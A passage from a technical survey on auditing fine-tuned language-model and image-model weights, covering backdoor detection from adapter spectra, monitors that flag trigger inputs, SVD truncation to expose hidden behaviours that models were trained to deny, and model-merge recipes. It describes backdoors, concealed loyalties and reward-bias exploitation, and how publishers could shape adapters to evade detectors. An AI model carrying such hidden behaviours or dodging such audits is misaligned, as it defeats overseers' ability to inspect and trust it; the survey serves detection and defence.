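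| Face attributes | AUROC (chance is 50) | 49–61 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Bird attributes | AUROC | 48–50 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| Emotions in text | AUROC | 49–52 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | Mean error, in points | 0.77–1.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Finding adapters for the same task | NDCG@10 (0 to 100) | 25–28 | 44.0 | 65.7 |

The factorisation ambiguity matters. On faces, the raw-matrix networks did little better than chance, and W2T fell nearly to their level when Han and colleagues removed the canonical form. GLNet almost matched the full W2T on faces, so the canonical form is one of at least two workable solutions.

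The emotion result is the most relevant to auditing language models, but it is weak. An AUROC of 61.3 means an adapter with a given emotion ranked above one without it about 61% of the time. Each adapter was trained on only one short text, so its weights may have contained little information about emotion.

Predicting accuracy worked much better, but it may be easier than it sounds. Learning rate and training length affect both the size of an update and the adapter's accuracy, so size alone might predict accuracy, but none of the baselines used size alone. Retrieval was also uneven. For grade-school mathematics, plain cosine similarity between raw weights scored 33.4, compared with 25.0 for W2T.

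To use this method, an auditor would need thousands of labelled adapters for a similar base model, and could test only for properties that the labels cover. The network transferred from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5 with little loss, but those models are closely related.

### Adapters as Data

In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the raw matrices of face adapters, without first converting them to a canonical form. The adapters are for Realistic Vision 5.1, a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers drew 8,192 adapters from a public collection of 64,974 and trained on about 5,734 of them. Each adapter has rank 1 and 99,648 weights, which the autoencoder compresses to 79,872 numbers.

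Their baseline applied the same operations directly to the raw weights. To edit an attribute, they fitted a linear direction that separated adapters with the attribute from those without it, then moved an adapter along that direction. For baldness, which applies to only 2.5% of the collection, this made the hairline recede gradually while the rest of the face stayed much the same. Editing worked about equally well in the raw weights and in the autoencoder's space, so the autoencoder didn't help with it.

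The autoencoder did make adapters more robust to noise. With noise at 75% of each space's standard deviation, most faces edited through the raw weights had turned into texture, while those edited through the autoencoder remained recognisable. But a decoder that has only produced face adapters may turn a damaged input back into a face. That helps when generating new adapters, but it could hide something unusual in an adapter being audited.

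Rank 1 is also the easiest case for raw matrices. $G$ is then a single number, so equivalent files differ only in how they divide the scale and sign between $B$ and $A$. At rank 2, $G$ has four free numbers. Grävinghoff and colleagues trained one autoencoder on both ranks and compared the original and rebuilt images using LPIPS, where lower is better. It scored 0.29 on rank-1 adapters and 0.35 on rank-2 adapters. The autoencoder trained only on rank 1 scored 0.22 on rank-1 adapters. The extra ambiguity at rank 2 might explain part of the gap, but they didn't test a canonical form.

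The held-out scores for attributes are probably too high, because the public collection contains only 9,256 distinct faces and adapters for the same face could appear in both the training and test sets.

### Matching singular vectors with a dictionary

Both methods learn from a collection of adapters. A released dictionary might let an auditor interpret a single adapter, if the adapter's singular vectors lie in the same space as the dictionary's directions.

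Whether an adapter's left or right vectors lie in the residual stream depends on which matrix it modifies. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) separates matrices into writers and readers. The attention output projection and the MLP down projection are writers. They add to the residual stream, so their left vectors lie in it. The query, key, value, gate and up projections are readers. They take the stream as input, so their right vectors lie in it.

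Let $e_j$ be row $j$ of the dictionary's encoder and $d_j$ column $j$ of its decoder. Four comparisons are then possible:

| Comparison | What a high cosine suggests |
|---|---|
| $v_i$ with $e_j$ | The adapter and latent $j$ respond to similar inputs |
| $v_i$ with $d_j$ | The adapter responds when latent $j$ is active |
| $u_i$ with $d_j$ | The adapter writes the direction that latent $j$ stands for |
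| $u_i$ with $e_j$ | The adapter's output changes the score of latent $j$ |

Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, an auditor should check both $u_i$ and $-u_i$, and likewise for $v_i$.

Many adapters, including all those in the two studies above, change only the query and value projections, neither of which writes directly to the residual stream. For such adapters, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, multiply the value and output matrices of each attention head and decompose the change in the product, whose output directions do lie in the residual stream. Their formulas put the input on the left of the matrix, so the roles of the left and right vectors are the reverse of those here.

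They also provide the best evidence that matching can work. They fine-tuned CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space, on flowers, pets or birds, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Without using any images, they described each singular vector of the weight change as a combination of a few text concepts. A language model judged most of the vectors relevant to the training subject. The pet model's vectors, for example, matched "english bulldog" and "bordeaux mastiff". But the concepts were embedded phrases rather than SAE latents, and CLIP's shared space makes the match unusually direct.

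Nobody seems to have published the same test for a language-model adapter and a released SAE dictionary. The closest is Prasanth K's comparison, described earlier, which used diff-SAE directions instead of singular vectors. The average similarity was at chance level, but there were a few real matches. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of the directions (about 40 to 100 of 16,384) had a cosine of at least 0.3 with a Gemma Scope direction, which random directions in that space would essentially never reach.

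Describing a singular vector with a combination of latents, as Gentile and colleagues do with concepts, is probably better than using only the closest latent. If an adapter writes two related concepts, the SVD can return two mixtures of them, neither of which closely matches either latent, because singular vectors must be perpendicular and dictionary directions need not be.

### Normalisation and layer mismatch

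A reader receives the residual stream only after normalisation, which rescales the whole vector and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Only the gains change the vector's direction. If the second input in the earlier example had a gain of 3 and the first a gain of 1, the leading right vector would turn from 45° to about 75°. Gentile and colleagues multiply the gains into the neighbouring matrices before decomposing them, while Petrowitsch and colleagues ignore the gains for readers. An auditor matching against a dictionary trained on the raw stream should include the gains.

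Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, so their left vectors need a similar correction.

The dictionary must also come from the right layer. The attention readers in block 12 take the output of block 11 as input, so their right vectors should be compared with the block 11 dictionary, while left vectors from block 12 should be compared with the block 12 dictionary. The MLP readers take their input from the residual stream between the two sublayers, and none of the released residual-stream dictionaries matches that point exactly.

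Even neighbouring layers can be hard to match by direction. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a latent in the residual stream before a layer and a latent in that layer's MLP output jointly predicted a latent after the layer. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the later latent changed by at least two standard deviations.

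They found 38,125 strong effects in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and in 88.0% of them neither earlier latent had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. In Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, the figure was 53.6%. These were effects within a base model rather than an adapter's effects, but a low cosine probably does not rule out a strong influence on a latent for adapters either.

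Later layers add to the problem. When Petrowitsch and colleagues translated written directions into vocabulary words, correcting for the average effect of later layers improved results in all 12 settings. Matching is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist latents, which the auditor should then check by running the model.

### Full fine-tunes

A full fine-tune has no $B$ and $A$, so the auditor has to subtract the base weights and decompose the result. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) does this for both full fine-tunes and adapters. It keeps the top 20 left singular vectors for each matrix that writes to the residual stream, a total of 40 per layer, but interpreting them still requires activations.

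With an adapter, the $r$ directions for each matrix are the complete change. With a full fine-tune, the first 20 may be only a small part of it. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, found that the differences between Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a full fine-tune of it, had fairly high rank. They also tried replacing the weight differences of Llama 2-7B Chat with low-rank approximations:

| Model | GSM8K mathematics | MT-Bench conversation |
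|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B (base) | 13.6 | – |
| Llama 2-7B Chat | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Base plus rank-16 approximation | 7.1 | 4.73 |
| Base plus rank-128 approximation | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| Base plus only the signs of $\Delta W$, with one scale per matrix | 18.3 | 6.31 |

The rank-16 version was worse at mathematics than the base model. The leading directions are therefore not a scaled-down version of the fine-tune, and an auditor who reads only those could miss much of what changed its behaviour. Keeping the signs takes about as much memory as the rank-128 version and worked better on both tests, which suggests that the change is spread widely across the weights.

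*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) subtracts a base model's weights from those of a released medical fine-tune and also finds a broad change, with high effective rank in many of the language decoder's 238 matrices. The paper uses this result only to choose which parts to test, since a large change in a matrix doesn't prove that the change affects behaviour.

Shuffling the hidden units makes both weight distance and this decomposition unreliable. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, it makes $\Delta W$ large in every direction. Ordinary adapters don't have this problem because they have to work with the public base model unchanged.

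*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests another way to detect an adapter that was merged before upload. LoRA tends to add new leading singular vectors to the fine-tuned matrix itself, whereas full fine-tuning slightly changes the existing ones. An auditor could look for these new vectors even when the difference from the base weights no longer has low rank, although heavy rounding might weaken them.

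### What each method costs

The table gives rough estimates for Qwen3-8B, which needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. They assume a rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices in each of its 36 layers and dictionaries with 65,536 latents.

| Job | Operations |
|---|---|
| Decompose the adapter | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Compare its directions with a dictionary at every layer | 2–4 × 10¹² |
| Decompose every weight difference of a full fine-tune | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
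| Run both models and a one-layer dictionary on 256,000 tokens | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Train a one-layer crosscoder on 100 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

Decomposing the adapter takes less arithmetic than running the model on a single token. On a GPU that sustains 300 trillion operations per second, the dictionary run would take about half a minute and the crosscoder between three and four hours, excluding time to load models and data. The SVD of a full fine-tune would take longer than an estimate based on its operation count, because GPUs perform SVDs inefficiently.

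Saving half a minute matters little for a single adapter, but it adds up in large surveys. At the speed Han and colleagues measured, decomposing 100,000 such adapters would take between five and six hours. Running a dictionary on all of them would take about a month on one GPU, or roughly half that if the auditor stored and reused the base model's activations.

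## What do weight-only methods detect, and what do they miss?

A decomposition that takes little compute is useful only if an auditor can use the results to tell harmful adapters from ordinary ones. Most tests of this have used backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could run a model for weeks without seeing the behaviour, but the training that created it must have changed the weights.

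Two papers from 2026 report perfect separation between clean and backdoored adapters, but they give conflicting accounts of what a backdoor looks like in the weights. Each detector may also be responding partly to other features of the training.

### Spectral statistics from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built separate sets of adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they calibrated a detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each. They trained the clean calibration adapters on eight datasets, including instructions, mathematics and code. The training data for each backdoored adapter contained one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", in 1, 3 or 5% of examples. Every adapter had rank 16 and changed the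 four attention matrices of layer 21.

For each matrix, the detector computes the largest singular value, the overall size of $\Delta W$, the kurtosis of its entries and two measures of concentration:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \qquad\quad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j \quad\text{with}\quad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t \sigma_t}$$

$E$ is the share of the leading direction, and the entropy $H$ is low when a few directions dominate. The four matrices give 20 numbers, which a logistic regression turns into a score.

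The detectors classified all 100 test adapters correctly for every model. But only 50 of those adapters were clean, which is too few to establish a very low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of clean adapters would still make no errors on a sample of 50 about one time in twenty.

The test also reused the datasets and triggers from calibration, although the test adapters came from new training runs. Calibrating on one trigger and testing on the other would have been a simple way to check whether the detector detects backdoors in general.

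The clean and backdoored adapters may differ in ways other than the backdoor. The description of the collections names the training datasets for the clean adapters, but gives only the trigger type and poisoning rate for the backdoored ones. If most of the backdoored adapters were trained on one or two datasets, the detector could have learned to recognise those datasets instead of the backdoors.

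The best evidence that the weights reveal the backdoor itself comes from the Llama adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the leading direction of the attention output update into vocabulary words and looked for the backdoor's output, a form of "HACKED", among the top 20, counting it as rank 21 if it was absent. The average rank was 4.75 with 5% of examples poisoned, 9.59 with 3%, and 20.35 with 1%. The output was often legible in the weights when the backdoor was strong, but almost never when it was weak. The detector also caught the weak backdoors, and we can't tell from this check how it did so.

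### The spread of update sizes

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) used a simpler statistic and fewer adapters. Each adapter turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct into a classifier that labels prompts as benign or as injection attacks (text meant to hijack a model). To create a backdoor, Lelle put a citation of an internet standard before each of 15 to 24 attack prompts, labelled these prompts benign and added them to 546 ordinary training examples. Lelle trained three adapters, each with a different random seed, at each of the ten poison counts, and compared these 30 backdoored adapters with four clean ones. On average, the trigger worked 31% of the time with 15 poisoned examples and 94% with 24.

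The adapters had rank 16 and changed seven matrices in each of 28 layers, a total of 196 modules. For each module $m$, with $d_m$ rows and $k_m$ columns, Lelle computed the size of the update relative to the size of the matrix:

$$s_m = \frac{\|B_mA_m\|_F}{\sqrt{d_m k_m}}$$

The detection score is the standard deviation of $s_m$ across the 196 modules. It ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of $10^{-4}$) for the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for the backdoored ones.

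The four clean adapters are unlikely to have scored lowest by chance, even though this was the best of 19 statistics, because there are 46,376 ways to choose four adapters from 34. But Lelle didn't test the false positive rate on new clean adapters. The threshold was set at the highest clean score, which guarantees zero false positives on those four. A fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

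Lelle kept the base, task, ordinary examples, settings and number of training steps the same for the clean and backdoored adapters. Even so, the score does not simply track whether a backdoor works. An adapter trained with five poisoned examples scored 1.101, although its trigger never worked. That is higher than the average of 1.085 for adapters trained with 20, whose triggers worked about 70% of the time. The score may reflect unusual or contradictory examples in the training data. Adding the same number of odd but harmless examples to a clean adapter's training data would test this.

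### Other models and ranks

Lelle repeated the experiment at other ranks and on two other models. The table gives the AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for the spread and the average of the module sizes.

| Base model and rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUROC, spread | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
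| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rank 16 | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The Llama result is weak evidence for the average. With three adapters in each group, any one statistic has a 5% chance of separating them perfectly in a given direction by luck, and Lelle tried many statistics. The results at ranks 8 and 32 are more convincing because the same statistic had already worked at rank 16. However, the rank-16 threshold did not carry over to the other ranks, as it missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

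On the 7B model, no statistic had an AUROC above 0.70, and the best one caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters. Adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had almost the same range of scores as the clean ones, even though their trigger worked 96% of the time. This was because the random seed affected the score more than the poisoning did, and an auditor doesn't know which seed a publisher used.

A test that ran the adapters transferred better to other models. Lelle put candidate phrases in front of attack prompts and checked whether any made the classifier fail unusually often. The thresholds from Qwen 1.5B also worked on the adapters Lelle tested for Qwen 7B and Llama. But this test depends on guessing phrases close to the trigger. For a different trigger, with no similar phrase on the list, the largest gap between phrases identified backdoored adapters no better than chance.

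### Conflicting signatures

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the concentration of a matrix's update was more informative than its size, which on its own had an average AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.61. But in Lelle's Qwen 1.5B adapters, size was the most informative measure, and most measures of concentration did little better than chance.

Part of the reason may be that the studies examined different weights. In Lelle's adapters, poisoning increased the average size of the MLP updates by 1.9 to 2.9%, and that of the attention updates by only 0.4 to 1.4%. The adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues didn't change the MLP at all. The backdoors also differed, and making a model output a fixed word may leave a different trace from making it switch between two ordinary labels. Either way, an auditor has little reason to expect all backdoors to leave the same signature.

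The size of a matrix's update is also a poor guide to whether that matrix produces the behaviour. Lelle took one backdoored adapter and, in four neighbouring layers, replaced the outputs of one type of matrix at a time with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the MLP down projection cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the gate projection, whose updates had grown the most, cut it to 10%. Replacing the attention value projection never brought it below 47%.

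Ordinary processing can hide differences this small. In the Nemotron example described earlier, merging an adapter into bfloat16 weights removed two thirds of the update's norm, whereas Lelle's groups differ by only 1 to 3%. An auditor should therefore not apply a threshold derived from separate adapters to an update recovered from a merged model.

### Training a model to describe its own weight change

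An auditor can't learn what an adapter does from a detector's score. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which aims to describe what a fine-tune learned. DIT trains one extra LoRA adapter that an auditor can add to any compatible fine-tune of the same base. The auditor then asks the fine-tune what it learned.

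The training data consists of triplets $(M_i, q_i, y_i)$: a fine-tuned model, a question about its training, and the correct answer. Goel and colleagues produced each model themselves, so they knew the answers. The DIT adapter $A$ is the only part that changes during training, and it learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}\left(M_i \oplus A,\; q_i,\; y_i\right)$$

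where $M_i \oplus A$ is the fine-tune with the DIT adapter attached and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the words of the answer. Because the same $A$ has to work for thousands of different models, it cannot memorise one answer. It has to make each model's own changes show up in the output.

The main DIT experiment used 4,760 rank-1 fine-tunes, each with its own hidden topic. One, for example, brought up the NBA whenever a prompt began with a particular code, and otherwise behaved normally. The DIT adapter was trained on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

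| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the fine-tune directly | 1.21 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| DIT | 4.76 |

DIT did about as well as a method that asked 20 questions with the secret code included. It also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, so it had not merely learned to recognise codes. The adapter trained on rank-1 fine-tunes also worked on higher-rank ones. It performed well on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse on those of Qwen3-4B.

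A DIT adapter seems to learn only one kind of change, so an auditor has to know in advance what kind to look for. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind a set of fictional news stories, and it scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. When they swapped the tasks, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, close to the scores from asking the model directly.

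DIT also couldn't recover triggers. Goel and colleagues trained versions to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and all five models got 0 of 100 right. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding an input that sets off a behaviour may be inherently harder than producing the behaviour, much as finding the password that makes a program print "yes" is harder than seeing that the program can print it.

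There is also no measured false alarm rate for harmless models, because every fine-tune in the topic test had a hidden topic. DIT starts from a weight difference but runs the model to get an answer. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter learns to interpret the weight change or the resulting activations.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

Another method, SVD rank truncation, changes the fine-tune before the auditor questions it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) replaces each weight difference with its leading component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, and adds this to the base weights. A publisher may train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then train it to deny that behaviour. If the behaviour lies mostly in the strongest direction and the denial in the weaker ones, truncation should remove the denial.

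The test used models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and trained not to confess them. According to the forum post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, the researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions inviting it to admit to unusual traits. GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

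It succeeded for 85 to 98% of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18 to 38% of those that had learned it from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found the document-trained models easier to audit in general. Before being trained to deny the behaviour, they confessed to it 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the conversation-trained models, which may have confessed less because they never learned to describe their behaviour.

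The explanation for the successes remains unproven, as the researchers acknowledge. They measured the stable rank of the weight differences,

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

which was mostly between 1 and 2 in the document-trained example they examined. The leading component therefore held at least half of the squared size in most matrices. Truncation also makes the whole update smaller, and that alone might weaken the denial. Shrinking the full update by the same amount would be a useful control, but the post doesn't report one.

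The task is also easier when each model has only one hidden behaviour. The researchers tried a model trained to exploit 52 different biases in a scoring system. GPT-5 identified none of the biases from the leading component alone, and three of them from either two or three components. With three components, it also began to suspect the scoring system. Broad fine-tunes are likely to be harder still, since the rank-16 approximation of Llama 2-7B Chat described earlier was worse at mathematics than the base model.

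### Monitoring activations along weight-difference directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the singular vectors to monitor a model in use. For each of the 40 directions they keep per layer, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations during ordinary use. It flags any input with a token whose similarity falls outside that range, then widens the range to include the new value.

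After calibration on ordinary conversations, the monitor flagged 93 to 100% of inputs containing a trigger across nine kinds of backdoored model, made with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its false positive rate was below 1%. For three models trained to forget a subject, it flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about that subject.

The false positive rate also has a theoretical upper bound. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the newest of $n$ inputs has at most a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low for any one direction. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take 256,000 inputs. In practice the rate fell much faster, probably because many directions respond to the same inputs.

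The monitor can catch a trigger only when somebody uses it. It may miss later uses, because the first one widens the range. It therefore suits a company running a downloaded model better than an auditor inspecting one before release.

The results also show the risk of looking at only the strongest direction. In one backdoored model, a direction that cleanly separated inputs with the trigger from those without it ranked twelfth in its matrix, so rank truncation would have discarded it.

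Zhong and Raghunathan also applied this approach to official chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They found directions related to mathematics, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and checked some of these findings against OLMo's public training data. Few other weight-based results come from models that were not altered for the experiment.

### Finding undisclosed concepts in image adapters

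*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, an October 2026 study of image generators, uses both the adapter's weights and the model's outputs. It first searches, without generating images, for prompts that align with the adapter's two leading input directions. It then generates images from a shortlist of those prompts, with and without the adapter, and picks the prompt that best reveals what the adapter learned.

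Removing the weight-guided search raised the average distance between the generated images and the true concept from 0.114 to 0.393, while removing the image comparison raised it only to 0.130. The weights were therefore much more useful than the image comparison for finding a good prompt. But a reviewer still has to look at the images to learn what the adapter produces, such as a particular actor's face. The researchers also warn that failing to find a concept doesn't show that an adapter is harmless.

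### Publishers who adapt to the detector

Both backdoor studies assume that the publisher isn't trying to avoid detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that a publisher who knew which statistics they use could make a harmful update look more ordinary, though this might make the backdoor less reliable. Neither study measures the effect on reliability.

The image study tested one form of evasion, in which the publisher trains the adapter to avoid concentrating its change in a few directions. Of the adapters that still produced the hidden concept, only 4% escaped detection. This is encouraging, but the study tested only one fixed strategy, and its detection method also examines outputs. A score based on weights alone could be easier to evade. Auditors should therefore run the model with a random sample of the adapters that pass a weight-based screen, especially when a publisher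 might have a reason to hide something.

### Choosing which adapters to run

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 adapters have a backdoor, and a detector catches 99% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 99 backdoored adapters and 999 clean ones, so about one flag in eleven is correct. A flag is not enough to accuse a publisher, but checking only the flagged adapters saves a lot of time. At half a minute each, running a dictionary on them takes about nine hours, compared with about a month for all 100,000.

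To get a 1% false-positive rate, an auditor can score 99 clean adapters and use the highest score as the threshold. The next clean adapter then has a 1% chance of exceeding it. The 99 should have the same base model, rank and modified matrices as the adapter being tested, but vary in seed, task and training length. If that is too expensive, the auditor can rank public adapters of the same kind against one another and start with the most unusual.

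An auditor generally has to run an unusual adapter to find out what it does. For anything subtler than a strong "HACKED" backdoor, the auditor can use the weights to choose which layers and directions to examine, but then needs activations or outputs to identify the behaviour and confirm that the adapter causes it.

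## What can be compared when a model is a merge of several others?

Unlike an adapter or an ordinary fine-tune, which has one base and one training history, a merge has several parents. The auditor has to decide which model to subtract, and that choice changes what the comparison measures.

Most merges combine fine-tunes of the same base. A parent's task vector is its weights minus those of the common base:

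$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

This is the weight difference from earlier sections, taken over all of the model's matrices at once. *αTransfer* (2026) fits most merging recipes into a single formula:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\tilde\tau_i$$

Here $\tilde\tau_i$ is a possibly edited copy of parent $i$'s task vector, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The recipes differ mainly in how they edit the task vectors.

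### How the main recipes work

Weighted averaging does no editing. When the weights $\lambda_i$ sum to one, averaging the parents is the same as adding their scaled task vectors to the base, as *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026) shows:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\tau_i$$

Each parent's change keeps its direction but shrinks to a fraction $\lambda_i$ of its size. A change that all the parents share keeps its full size. For example, suppose A and B both started from a vendor's chat model, and $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model. Both task vectors then include the change from the vendor's chat training, and half of that change from each parent adds up to the full change.

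Task arithmetic uses the same sum but lets the weights add up to any number. Two task vectors weighted at 0.5 each give the plain average, as *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) points out. Weighting both at 1.0 keeps both changes at full size but risks interference between them. A negative weight subtracts a change. People use this to remove behaviours such as toxic language, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

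SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) blends two parents along an arc instead of a straight line. If $\varphi$ is the angle between their weights and $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the formula given in tianpan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026) amounts to

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta_B$$

Fine-tunes of the same base usually have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, which is an angle of about 8° or less. At $t = 0.5$ both coefficients are then about 0.501, so the result is nearly a plain average. But publishers often vary $t$ from layer to layer. In the first layer of NeuralPipe-7B, a merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, the attention matrices come entirely from one parent and the MLP matrices entirely from the other. The parents are swapped in the last layer.

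TIES edits the task vectors in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes and setting the rest to zero. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), which merged up to 12 public fine-tunes at a time, kept the top 10%.
2. For each individual weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the non-zero changes that have this sign.

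Suppose three parents changed a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.5. The total is positive (+0.1), so TIES averages the two positive changes to get +0.3 and discards the third, even though it was the largest. But a large change that only one parent made isn't diluted, apart from any scaling of the final sum.

DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. At a density of 0.3, it keeps each change with a probability of 30% and divides it by 0.3. The expected change stays the same, but the squared length of the task vector grows to about 3.3 times the original, and the increase is noise. A common variant, DARE-TIES, then applies the sign rule.

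Stacking copies whole layers from one or more models into a new sequence. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the most widely used merging tool and names Goliath-120b as a popular model made this way. The copied weights are unchanged, but some layers receive inputs unlike those they received in training.

Merges can also be parents of other merges. If a model has a weight of 0.5 in one average, and the result has a weight of 0.5 in a second average, the original model's weight in the final merge is 0.25.

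### What publishers disclose

A MergeKit recipe is a short text file that records nearly everything an auditor would want: the merge method, the parent models, the base model, the weight given to each parent and the numerical format. It can also set the tokenizer and chat template, which may come from different parents. According to Arcee's *mergekit* page, the tool also writes a basic model card, which the uploader can use, edit or replace.

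The metadata on Hugging Face contains much less information. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide tells uploaders to list the parent models, from which the site infers that the model is a merge, but it describes no field for the merge method or the weight given to each parent. In a discussion on the site, *Add base_model*, the entry for a 120-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lists the same 70-billion-parameter model seven times, presumably once for each slice of layers, without identifying the layers. The discussion also notes that a quantized copy of a merge cannot be declared as both a quantization and a merge.

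A merge may be impossible to reproduce even from a detailed recipe. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) gives its full DARE settings, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and densities of 1.0 and 0.3, but identifies one parent only as "SFT-v1". Reproducing a DARE merge also requires the original random seed, because DARE chooses at random which changes to drop.

The number of merges that come with a complete recipe is unknown. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of model families and named them as a subject for further work. The gap matters mostly for language models, where merging is about 35 times more common than in computer vision, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*.

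### Choosing what to subtract

Take an equal merge of A and B, $\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tfrac12\tau_A + \tfrac12\tau_B$. If the model card mentions only A, the auditor will probably subtract A:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_A = \tfrac12\tau_B - \tfrac12\tau_A$$

Compared with A, the merge shows half of B's change as new and half of A's change with its sign reversed. Suppose A was trained to refuse legal questions. The merge still has a weaker form of that refusal, but the comparison makes it look as if someone had trained the refusal away.

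| Model subtracted | What remains |
|---|---|
| Common base | $\tfrac12\tau_A + \tfrac12\tau_B$ |
| Parent A | $\tfrac12\tau_B - \tfrac12\tau_A$ |
| Parent B | $\tfrac12\tau_A - \tfrac12\tau_B$ |
| The auditor's own merge, made from the published recipe | Rounding, plus anything done after merging |

The common base is the best default because comparing the merge with it shows everything the merge inherited. When the recipe is complete, the comparison in the last row is the most useful. If the auditor repeats the merge and gets different weights, the publisher either described the merge wrongly or changed the model afterwards. The auditor can then study the difference like any other fine-tune.

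A dictionary can exaggerate how much of a trait a merge has removed. Suppose a latent has a score of 8 in A, 0 in B and 0 in the base, and its encoder sets any score below 5 to zero. If activations blend in the same way as weights, the latent's score in the merge is about 4, so the dictionary's output is zero. The trait seems to have vanished, although about half of the activation along its direction remains. Auditors should therefore also look at scores before the threshold is applied.

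It is less certain that activations do blend this way. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that they approximately do for fine-tunes of one base, in tests on small image classifiers. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measured how far a merged model's activations lay from a parent's, using the same prompts raw and wrapped in a format. Wrapping reduced the interference visible in the output about twentyfold, but the distance stayed between 0.99 and 1.34 times its value on the raw prompts. A merge can evidently be far from its parent internally without behaving very differently, so the distances need to be read with caution.

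The auditor can trace a latent to its source by running the base, parents A and B, and the merge on the same tokens. A latent that is stronger in A and in the merge, but not in B, probably came from A. One that is stronger only in the merge came from an interaction between the parents or from later training.

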